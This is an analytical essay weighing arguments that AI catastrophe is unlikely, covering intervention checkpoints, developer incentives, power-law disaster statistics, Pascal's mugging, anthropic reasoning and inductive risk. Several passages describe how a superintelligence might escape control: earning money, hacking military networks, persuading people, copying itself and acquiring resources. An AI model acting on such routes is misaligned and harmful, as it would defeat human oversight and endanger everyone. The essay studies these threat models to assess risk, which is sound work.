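Some optimists hope that humanity will get more than one chance. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues point out that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy, chips and raw materials. It could do without them only if somebody had automated everything from mining and shipping to power plants and chip factories. It could kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to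 build autonomous versions of those weapons. The researchers call these steps checkpoints, at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other versions of this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023, he was warning of an existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

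Swoboda and colleagues then set out the argument in steps. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and people have an opportunity to intervene at each one, so people can prevent the catastrophe. Even if every step is right, the conclusion is only that people *can* prevent it. Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires knowing how likely they are to do so, just as a life insurer needs to know how many smokers quit, and not only that they can.

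They also doubt some of the steps. Once a superintelligence existed, it might earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, persuade people to help it and store copies of itself in many places, so the later checkpoints might offer little protection. The most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build it. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to, but new abilities can appear in AI models unexpectedly, and none of the leading labs joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

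Having several checkpoints helps a great deal if they fail independently. A response to the hidden danger in the table has a 26% chance of working, so three independent chances would cut the risk from 30% to about 12%. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that people ever recognise the danger, and that once they do, each checkpoint gives them a 64% chance of stopping it. Three checkpoints would then cut the risk only to about 19%, and adding more could not bring it below 18%, because there is a 60% chance that nobody sees any reason to use them.

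In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look in more detail at one way of stopping, a ban on research that would make AI more powerful. They see three obstacles. People do not agree that AI threatens their existence, governments and companies have strong incentives to build it, and even those who accept the danger may fail to coordinate because they are racing each other. They suggest that a ban might still come about if people decide on it through public debate, if AI systems themselves persuade people, or if accidents frighten everyone into agreement.

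Small accidents are likely, but only larger, less likely ones persuade people. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI must clearly have caused the accident, and that it must not seem like something a small adjustment would have prevented. LeCun blames the incidents on leaky containment, which suggests that a small adjustment would have prevented them. His diagnosis may be correct, and acting on it would make the next test safer, but it also makes the incidents less likely to lead to a ban.

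Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives an estimate of the overall danger. A hypothetical optimist about bans might give a 5% chance that scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If they don't, a ban has a 30% chance of stopping it. If the ban fails too, there is a 20% chance that powerful AI systems have no goal that requires destroying humanity. If they do have such a goal, there is a 10% chance that people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The risk of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. Without any prospect of a ban it would be 68%, so even this optimist expects a ban to remove less than a third of the danger. The figures cover thousands of years, and "destruction" includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy.

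Dung, a philosopher replying in the same journal, thinks the method tends to overestimate the risk because people will overlook some ways humanity could survive. For example, several powerful AI systems might prevent each other from taking over, even if none of them cared about people. He would treat the result as an upper bound and get a lower bound from the more usual method of adding up the probabilities of specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The upper bound is reliable only if the probabilities assigned to each safeguard are about right.

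### Where severity stops mattering

The prevention argument assumes that the people making the decision care more as the outcome gets worse. For a company, that may be true only up to a point. Suppose a developer gains G if it launches a system and all goes well, loses its own stake L if there is a catastrophe, and gets nothing if it doesn't launch. With p now standing for the risk that it sees in launching, its expected gain is

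(1 − p)G − pL,

which is positive as long as p is below G/(G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 90, the developer goes ahead at any risk below 10%. L cannot be more than the developer has to lose. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company and kill its staff, making it a hundred times worse for everyone else does not change the 10% threshold. If the developer had to bear a social loss of 10,000, it would stop at a risk of about 0.1%. At any risk between 0.1% and 10%, the developer expects to gain from launching, even though the expected harm to the public outweighs that gain.

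People who run AI companies also have children and care about strangers, so they may stand to lose much more than the value of their shares. Governments can increase that potential loss through fines and liability, although no one could collect damages if the catastrophe bankrupted the company or killed everyone who could sue. Even so, decision-makers will accept more risk than the public should unless they weigh other people's losses almost as heavily as their own.

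Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, makes this point in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024). He calls the risk an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision, and compares AI companies with fossil fuel companies. He also thinks developers can easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time, because nobody can yet prove them wrong.

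A race strengthens the incentive to launch. If a rival will launch an equally dangerous system anyway, and a second launch adds no further risk, the developer loses L with probability p whether or not it launches. Launching adds an expected gain of (1 − p)G, which is positive whenever p is below 1. The size of L therefore doesn't affect the decision, and a developer could launch even if it thought the catastrophe was both terrible and likely.

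Bengio worries that governments will reason similarly, because a rival country's supremacy is a more familiar danger than losing control of AI. He thinks treaties could help if governments share an interest in them and can check that others comply. Governments would share that interest if their leaders believed AI could cause extinction. Checking compliance is harder because software is easy to hide, so he suggests building controls into the advanced chips that developers need for training.

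Even unselfish developers may not hold back. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning groups can each take a step that would affect everyone, they may all judge honestly whether it would do more good than harm, but their judgements contain errors, and the group with the most optimistic estimate is the one that acts. If the step is in fact too dangerous, and each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one takes it is 10% with one group, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The chance rises more slowly if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each group give weight to the others' views before acting alone.

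LeCun's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is in some tension with his confidence in restraint. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reported that in November 2026 he accused Amodei, who runs Anthropic, of exaggerating dangers so that governments would outlaw such models. Open models may be worth having because they spread knowledge and prevent a few companies from controlling it. But if a dangerous one were released, its developer could not switch off other people's copies, and safety would depend on the judgement of everyone who had a copy.

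### Confidence that defeats itself

Schubert suggests that some people may predict disaster outright, rather than warn that it will strike unless somebody acts, because they want to prompt action that prevents it. Listeners know that somebody usually does act, so a conditional warning may leave them feeling no need to help. An outright prediction is less likely to have that effect.

He adds that optimistic forecasts may defeat themselves too. Suppose a forecaster assumes an 80% chance that people will be willing to pay for safety and, using the first row of the table, announces a 13% risk. Legislators read that the problem is under control and abandon a bill, and donors move on to other causes. If the chance that people will pay falls to 40%, the risk rises to 21%, even though the forecaster was right about what people would have done without hearing the forecast.

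This problem arises when the forecast depends on the work of the people who relax, as when a lifeguard goes home because swimmers rarely drown at beaches with a lifeguard.

Richards and colleagues come close to making the lifeguard's mistake. They cite the checkpoints as one reason why extinction by a rogue superintelligence should not be a global priority. But they describe the checkpoints as red flags, and someone has to decide in advance what counts as a red flag and then watch for it. They accept that some research on the danger should continue, so they disagree with Bengio partly about how many people should be watching.

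Barnett avoids the mistake by drawing a narrower conclusion. He tells people who already work on AI risk to leave the problems that governments will probably tackle anyway and concentrate on those governments will probably neglect, such as the risk that AI systems' values will drift over the long term. He says explicitly that nobody should become complacent.

Preventing one disaster can also make it harder to prevent a later one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, though they do not claim that people should let any particular accident happen. They want safety researchers to use accidents and near-accidents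 to press for a ban. Publicising near-accidents seems much better than relying on accidents, since it could warn people without anyone dying.

### An AI that holds itself back

In some versions of the argument, the AI itself chooses not to cause the catastrophe. Richards and colleagues say that a superintelligence would try to preserve people out of self-interest, because it would realise that it needs them as much as they need oxygen-producing plants. But this reason would hold only while the AI depended on people, and companies are working to automate as much as they can. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a moral version in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing people is wrong.

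The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave this idea a more careful defence in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). The usual argument for AI risk combines the claim that AI could become intelligent enough to escape human control with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. But they think escaping human control would take general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

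Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. The usual argument requires the machine to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, without ever thinking that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it hard to see why a machine able to think so broadly would never have that thought.

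The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the machine could fully understand the thought that other things matter more and still keep pursuing its goal. To decide whether to change that goal, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is winning at Go. By that standard, coming to care about people would be a mistake, because it would then win less often.

Häggström's reply shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee restraint, but an AI might still care about people because its developers trained it to. Such an AI might hold back most firmly from the worst acts, as the prevention argument requires. Developers can investigate whether a particular system has that concern by studying its training and behaviour. Bengio thinks the clues from safety research so far are evidence against such concern. He adds that kindness in most AI systems would not be enough, because a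 small minority of people who would welcome rule by AI could deliberately give one a drive to preserve itself.

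## The case that very large catastrophes are rare

Unlike the prevention argument, which depends on how people respond to a danger, the size argument relies only on the record of past disasters. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) state in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that most very harmful events have tiny probabilities, but they give no figures. Researchers who have counted disasters find that the claim is much truer of some kinds of disaster than of others.

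### How quickly disasters become rarer

For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event above a given size follows a power law. The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, writes it as

P(S > s) = k·s^−α,

where S is the size of an event in deaths, dollars or energy, k sets how common such events are overall, and α sets how quickly the large ones thin out. If α is 0.5, an event a thousand times larger is about 32 times rarer, because the square root of 1,000 is about 32. But it does a thousand times as much harm, so events of that size contribute about 32 times as much to the expected loss. If α is 1, the two effects cancel out. If α is above 1, small events do most of the harm.

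The table uses exponents that Hanson collected from earlier studies. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Disaster and measure of size | α | How much rarer an event ten times larger is | Its contribution to expected loss, compared with the smaller event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windstorms (energy) | 12 | a trillion times | almost nothing |
| Terrorist attacks (deaths) | 1.4 | 25 times | 0.4 times |
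| Floods (deaths) | 1.35 | 22 times | 0.4 times |
| Hurricanes (deaths) | 0.58 | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Earthquakes (deaths) | 0.41 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Wars (deaths) | 0.41 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |

The argument that larger catastrophes are less likely is overwhelming for windstorms but weak for wars. A war that kills a billion people should be judged only about 17 times less likely than one that kills a million. Hanson concludes that anyone willing to spend money on preventing small wars should spend far more on preventing the largest.

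Lewis Fry Richardson first noticed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, using wars fought between 1820 and 1945. Clauset (2019) checked this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, applying modern methods to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The exponent is 1.53 for the frequency of wars of roughly a given size, and 0.53 for the frequency of wars above that size. Wars also begin at a steady average rate, as if at random. If both patterns continue, there is a 43% chance in any century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

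Some historians think the relative peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely. Clauset simulated many histories in which the causes of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one since 1945. The current peace would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from luck. Clauset does not deny that diplomacy and trade may have helped, but he argues that the data cannot yet show it.

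Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and estimated an α of about 0.67. A power law with α below 1 and no upper limit has an infinite average, because occasional huge events keep raising the average as more events are counted. The true average must be finite, since no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, the average came to about 37 million deaths, roughly twice the simple average of the recorded conflicts. The simple average is lower because the worst wars that the curve allows are so rare that most of them haven't happened yet.

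The worst wars in Cirillo and Taleb's data, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19% of the world's population, so anyone who estimates the chance of extinction from the curve has to guess how it continues beyond that point. Hanson shows that the same war data can give very different estimates depending on this guess. If people differ little in their ability to survive, a war strong enough to kill almost everyone will kill everyone, and the chance is about 1 in 1,000 per year. If some people are much harder to kill, because they live somewhere remote or have stockpiled food, the chance is below 1 in 3 million. Remoteness would protect people much less from an AI that searched for survivors than from a war or an earthquake.

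### Extremes with a cause of their own

When a power law fits events of every size, it suggests that one process produces them all. On this view, a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some extremes have a different cause and are larger or more frequent than the curve for smaller events implies. He calls them dragon-kings. Paris is one, because the sizes of other French cities follow a power law and Paris is several times larger than that law implies. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralised government, which kept drawing people and power to the capital. Another dragon-king is the final break in a piece of material under strain, which releases many times more energy than the largest of the small cracks before it.

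His stock market example shows how a forecaster can go wrong by ignoring this. The Nasdaq falls 10% in one day about once every four years, or roughly one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen once in a billion trading days, or every 4 million years. Yet several crashes of that size have happened within living memory, because a fall frightens investors into selling, which causes the next fall.

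Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a similar feedback loop, in which an AI copies itself, acquires resources and uses them to acquire more. If these accounts are right, a forecaster could learn little about the chance of a disaster from statistics on minor AI failures, just as an engineer can learn little about the energy of the final break from small cracks. The accounts may be wrong, but the way to find out is to study whether AI systems can do these things.

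Sornette also thinks dragon-kings are more predictable than other extremes, because the feedback that produces them builds up beforehand and leaves signs. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares. To judge this record, one would need to know how many of the group's warnings were false alarms.

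### Which record to use

The size argument works only if the catastrophe is the same kind of event as those in the record, which is a demanding condition. Clauset left civil wars out of his study because they have different causes and relatively few of them are very large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) likewise finds that civil wars are less deadly than wars between states, although they last much longer. If two kinds of war don't belong on the same curve, it is far from obvious that AI catastrophes would belong on the same curve as wars.

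*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a post by an AI researcher, starts from the historical record, as competitive forecasters usually do. Since 1500, events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade have happened about twice a century. Events that killed at least 10% have happened about once every five centuries, so the author puts the chance of one in the next 25 years at 5%.

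The author notes that the past catastrophes were all wars, famines or epidemics, and that they either began on a vast scale or had some means of reaching it, such as a germ's ability to reproduce or an army's ability to coordinate. AI can copy itself, adapt and coordinate. However, none of the many technologies people have invented has directly caused a catastrophe of this size. After weighing these points, the author adds 10 percentage points for AI, which brings the total to 15%. The addition is a personal judgement, and it is twice the 5% taken from the historical record.

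The post also discusses extinctions of other species, where the answer depends heavily on which extinctions one counts. A typical species has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in any century. At that rate, about 4% of mammal species should have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34% did, probably in large part because humans arrived and hunted them. Extinction from AI therefore seems very unlikely if one treats humanity as a typical species, but not if one compares it with a species that died out in that period, such as the giant ground sloth. Counting more extinctions can't settle which comparison is right, because the disagreement is about whether AI would be to humans as humans were to the sloth.

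### Swapping the harm for a benefit

A reader can check whether an argument depends on an outcome's size or its badness by replacing the harm with an equally large benefit. If the argument gives equally good reason to think the benefit is unlikely, it doesn't depend on badness.

Power laws can describe benefits as well as harms. In Sornette's plot of more than a century of daily changes in the Dow Jones index, large gains become rarer with size at about the same rate as large losses. He also finds power laws in the box-office takings of Hollywood films. So someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone because events of that size are rare should be equally doubtful of a company's promise that AI will soon end all disease. If they accept the promise and dismiss the danger, they need a reason to think that great benefits are more common than great harms. They may have one, such as the long rise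 in living standards. Without one, they are dismissing the danger only because it is bad.

### "It is ridiculous"

Many people who dismiss the danger from AI call the idea ridiculous or science fiction, and give no argument about frequencies. The forum post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to turn this reaction into reasoning. In its example, a sceptic called Bob listens to a worried expert called Alice.

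1. Bob begins with no view about humanity's prospects. Most ways of arranging matter contain no people, so this starting point is bleak.
2. He then notices that the total value of what people consume has risen for 12,000 years, through plagues and wars. Extinction would end the trend, so the trend is evidence against it.
3. Alice has a good theory of why AI will break the trend. But many good theories have turned out to be wrong, and when one fails, Bob goes back to the trend.
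4. Bad ideas from science fiction reach Bob because they make good stories. Other bad ideas mostly don't reach him. So among the ideas he has heard, those from science fiction are worse on average.
5. Alice gains attention or donations if Bob believes her, so he should discount what she says.
6. Most discussion of the danger takes place online, where people lean towards gloom.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and the post's author points out a serious flaw in it. The curve that best fits the trend rises ever faster until it becomes infinite in 2047, and it gives no prediction for later years, so Bob can't use it to show that life will carry on as normal. A commenter adds that the curve measures production, not human welfare, so it could keep rising in an economy of machines with nobody left alive.

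The fourth step is ingenious, but it shows less than it seems to. Suppose there are 100 ideas, 50 of them from science fiction, and a fifth of each group is sound. Bob hears all 50 from science fiction but only the 10 sound ones from elsewhere. Of the 60 ideas he hears, 20 are sound, or a third. When he learns that one of them comes from science fiction, he should lower his estimate of its chance of being sound from a third to a fifth. That is the chance any of the 100 ideas had before Bob heard it, so the update only cancels the increase he made because the idea had reached him.

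Most of the steps apply equally to predictions of good outcomes. Science fiction is full of immortality and limitless energy, and a company that promises them has more to gain from Bob's belief than Alice does. The exception is the trend of past improvement, which favours good outcomes over bad ones, but a sudden leap to paradise would also depart from a steady trend.

The author thinks the argument is surprisingly strong but finds the case for danger stronger, or at least as strong. Replying to a comment, the author puts the risk at about 60%, made up of a 20% chance that Yudkowsky's account of AI is right and a 40% chance that it is wrong but AI causes a catastrophe for some other reason. The author also proposes checking how often such gut reactions were right in the past, and expects they usually were. Another commenter says Bob's rules of thumb are useful for deciding whether to look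 into Alice's theory but should mostly stop counting once he has. This is the same screening off as in the example of the two valves.

### The mugger's offer

A more radical proposal is to lower a claim's probability in direct proportion to its size. It began as an answer to a puzzle in decision theory. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who claims to have magic powers from outside this simulated world and threatens to use them to kill a certain number of people unless you hand over five dollars. The number is far too long to write out, though a few symbols can define it.

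The threat is absurd, but it is hard to explain why it should be ignored. One standard way to assign starting probabilities is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But a short description can specify an unimaginably large number, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Multiplying the two gives a vast expected loss, and someone who simply maximises expected value hands over the money.

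Hanson replied in a comment on 21 October 2007. The part quoted in Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* begins with others' suggestion to give a low starting probability to states of the world in which many people are hurt. Hanson proposed something different, and Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) sets out the reasoning. Very few people can be solely responsible for what happens to N others, because two people can't both be solely responsible for the same person's fate. A randomly chosen person therefore has a chance of roughly 1/N of being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

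The penalty cancels the size of the threat. Suppose the stranger provides evidence that is E times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. As long as E is much smaller than N, the expected number of lives at stake is about

N × (1/N) × E = E.

If the evidence favors the stranger's claim by a million to one, the threat counts as about a million lives whether the stranger mentions a billion people or a number too large to name, so exaggerating no longer helps.

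Yudkowsky's main objection is that for a large enough N, no evidence could ever be enough. He imagines the stranger tearing open the sky to reveal a control panel, and the listener replying that the starting probability was too low for this to matter. Later, a colleague of the listener discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the observations. If the equations are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support an enormous number of people, which would give people alive today enormous influence. The listener therefore has to reject the equations however good the data are, which seems a bad way to do physics.

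Evidence can realistically overcome the penalty when the numbers fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the hundred billion people who have ever lived. The penalty gives this a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. A person needs about 226 bits of evidence to overcome that, and the eyes deliver about a million bits a second. Yudkowsky finds the penalty unsatisfying, but he could not think of a better starting point than combining it with the penalty for complexity. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a similar refusal to believe the mugger, but accepts that evidence might still persuade someone that their actions had very large effects.

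Like power laws, the leverage penalty applies to harms and benefits alike. The stranger threatens to kill people in Yudkowsky's first version and offers to save lives in his second. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger offers Pascal a reward. The penalty is the same for all three claims if the numbers are the same.

The penalty is also less relevant to AI catastrophe than it might appear, because it applies to claims that a particular person can decide what happens to a great many others. "AI will kill everyone" is not such a claim, and neither is "an asteroid will kill everyone." "Your donation will save everyone" comes closer. With 8 billion lives at stake, offsetting the penalty for that claim takes about 33 bits of evidence, as much as the outcomes of 33 coin tosses provide. The head of a leading AI company could get that much from ordinary observations at work. If anything,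 applying the penalty makes extinction more likely, because it counts most heavily against a future in which vast numbers of descendants all depend on what people do now. Yudkowsky himself warns against inferring low probabilities from high stakes. He thinks the problem with Pascal's original wager is that its probability is so low.

### Predictions of doom that failed

People have often predicted the end of the world. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return by October 1844. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Sceptics about AI often cite these failures, and it is reasonable to trust a group of forecasters less when its predictions keep failing.

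But an unreliable warning isn't evidence of safety. If a smoke alarm goes off every night whether or not there is a fire, it shouldn't change how likely the family thinks a fire is. They should think a fire less likely only if the alarm goes off more often when there is none. Miller's failure gives people a reason to ignore others who calculate dates from the Book of Daniel, but it has very little bearing on warnings from a computer scientist who has tested AI models.

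In 2024 Scott Alexander complained about an even weaker version of the argument, in which someone names a single false alarm, such as an old fear of coffee, and concludes that AI is another. Nobody doubts that false alarms happen, so one more example adds almost nothing, especially if the speaker went looking for it. Someone could reply with tobacco or leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. The argument would need evidence that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had shown this, or perhaps could. He noticed that his own side does the same thing when it recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, which hardly anyone denies.

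Every prediction of extinction so far has failed, but no one could have observed otherwise, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to check it. If a prediction of paradise came true, people would be around to notice. The badness of the outcome therefore matters here, but only because it affects what evidence people can collect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom built on this point in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), arguing that it distorts estimates of natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Suppose a certain catastrophe had a 50% chance of striking a planet like Earth, and intelligent life had only a 10% chance of surviving or arising afterwards. Of 100 such planets, 50 escape the catastrophe, and 5 of the other 50 have intelligent life. Only 5 of the 55 civilisations, or 9%, will find traces of the catastrophe, although it struck half of the planets. A commenter on the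 "ridiculous" post uses the same idea against Bob's 12,000-year trend, which would look just as reassuring to any civilisation shortly before its first catastrophe destroyed it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He denies that people who estimate risks from the historical record suffer from anything like survivorship bias. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might agree. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner would not have been alive to observe the alternative, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, if the risk of extinction were 50% per century, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting ten centuries. If the risk were 1%, the chance would have been about 90%. Humanity did last, which strongly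 favours the lower figure if people may count their own survival as evidence. Those who believe in an anthropic shadow reply that survivors would find themselves alive at either level of risk.

Leslie's example of the prisoner makes Thomas's side the more persuasive, at least for dangers that have stayed the same throughout human history. But it does little to settle the argument about AI. The prisoner has learned something about those fifty marksmen and would be unwise to feel safe in front of a new squad. Similarly, humanity's long survival is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours, but AI systems did not exist for almost all of that time.

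## The case that high stakes change the proof required and not the probability

Someone can reject both the prevention argument and the size argument and still think the badness of a catastrophe matters a great deal. On this view, facts about the world determine how likely the catastrophe is, and its severity affects what people should do about it. For example, a family might insure an expensive house because they would lose a lot in a fire, without thinking that expensive houses burn more often.

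In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this point as familiar as "correlation is not causation". His main target is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. Price takes no position on how likely doomsday is. He objects that the editors dismissed a warning from leading researchers when they had neither the expertise nor the near-certainty needed to do so.

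### Where to draw the line

Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, and the loss has probability p if nobody takes the precaution. Doing nothing then costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

pL > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

The table shows how the line moves when the precaution costs 1 and the probability stays at 0.05%.

| Loss (L) | Act if p is above | Decision when p is 0.05% |
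|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Do nothing |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Do nothing |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Take the precaution |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | Take the precaution |

A larger loss lowers the probability at which a precaution is worth taking, but it doesn't change the probability of the catastrophe itself. A less effective precaution raises that threshold. If a precaution costs 1 unit and the catastrophe would cost 1,000, the threshold is 0.1% when the precaution removes all of the danger and 0.5% when it removes only a fifth.

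The rule also works for gains. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds it in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that people should inquire into what they do not know, even though Meno has made success seem unlikely. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, looking makes sense even at a 0.1% chance of success. The value of knowledge gives Socrates a reason to inquire, but it is not evidence that he will succeed.

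### Whether scientists should weigh the cost of error

The rule requires an estimate of p. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether people can make that estimate without considering the stakes.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argues that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

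Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests make it 99.9% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Whether the scientist declares the batch safe or applies the doctor's standard and rejects it, one of them gets the wrong answer. If the scientist reports the 99.9% instead, each can compare it with the probability they require.

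Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, and so has already judged the evidence good enough. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities, though he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, where physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

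Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the stakes affect research long before anyone reports a number. She examines inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, in studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. The researchers first have to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms, which lead to needless regulation, but misses more real effects, which lead to illness. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

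Interpreting the data also requires judgement. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times, first for that study, then in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and then in 1990 at the paper industry's request. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the last count could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its rules.

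Suppose 10 of 50 slides clearly show cancer and another 5 are borderline. A pathologist who worries most about public health might count the borderline cases and report a rate of 30%, while one who worries most about needless regulation might leave them out and report 20%. Someone who later uses Jeffrey's method will receive one of these figures and may never learn about the other.

The severity of cancer is still not evidence about how many tumours dioxin causes. Douglas agrees with Hempel that value judgements can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. But her examples show that a published probability may already have caution built into it. A regulator who takes the 30% figure and then sets a very low threshold for acting, because cancer is so bad, has counted that severity twice.

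Jeffrey's defenders could ask the pathologists to report both rates. That works for one judgement, but a long risk assessment contains dozens, and few readers could use every combination. For similar practical reasons, Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgements. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend a similar position against Brian MacGillivray, who thinks risk assessment should stay free of values. They argue that no formal method can settle all the trade-offs in an inquiry.

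### Whether stakes affect what a person may believe

Some philosophers go further and hold that high stakes can change what a person knows or may justifiably believe, as well as what the person should do, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026), a host learns that a guest has a life-threatening allergy. The host now needs better evidence for a belief about the food that may have been justified a minute earlier.

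The best-known case concerns a woman named Hannah, who remembers from a visit two weeks ago that her bank opens on Saturdays. If it hardly matters when she deposits a cheque, most people will agree that she knows the bank will be open this Saturday. If failing to deposit it by then would ruin her, they become reluctant to say so, although her memory is just as good.

Gao, in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, sets out an argument by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath that turns on three plausible ideas:

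1. People can know something even though there is a small chance that they are wrong.
2. Anyone who knows something can rely on it when deciding what to do.
3. Only matters that bear on the truth, such as evidence, affect whether someone knows.

These ideas conflict. When the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of error makes it foolish for Hannah to rely on the bank being open, so the second idea implies that she does not know it will be. The third then implies that she did not know when the stakes were low either. Fantl and McGrath give up the third idea. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, are tempted to give up the second, so that Hannah could know the bank will be open and still be unwise to risk everything on it.

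Most of this debate concerns outright belief rather than credence, where outright belief means treating a question as settled. In one version, which Goodsell and Hawthorne attribute to Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, high stakes raise the credence a person needs to count as believing something. An engineer who is 98% confident that a dam will hold might count as believing it will hold if there are only fields below it, but not if there is a town, even though her credence is the same in both cases.

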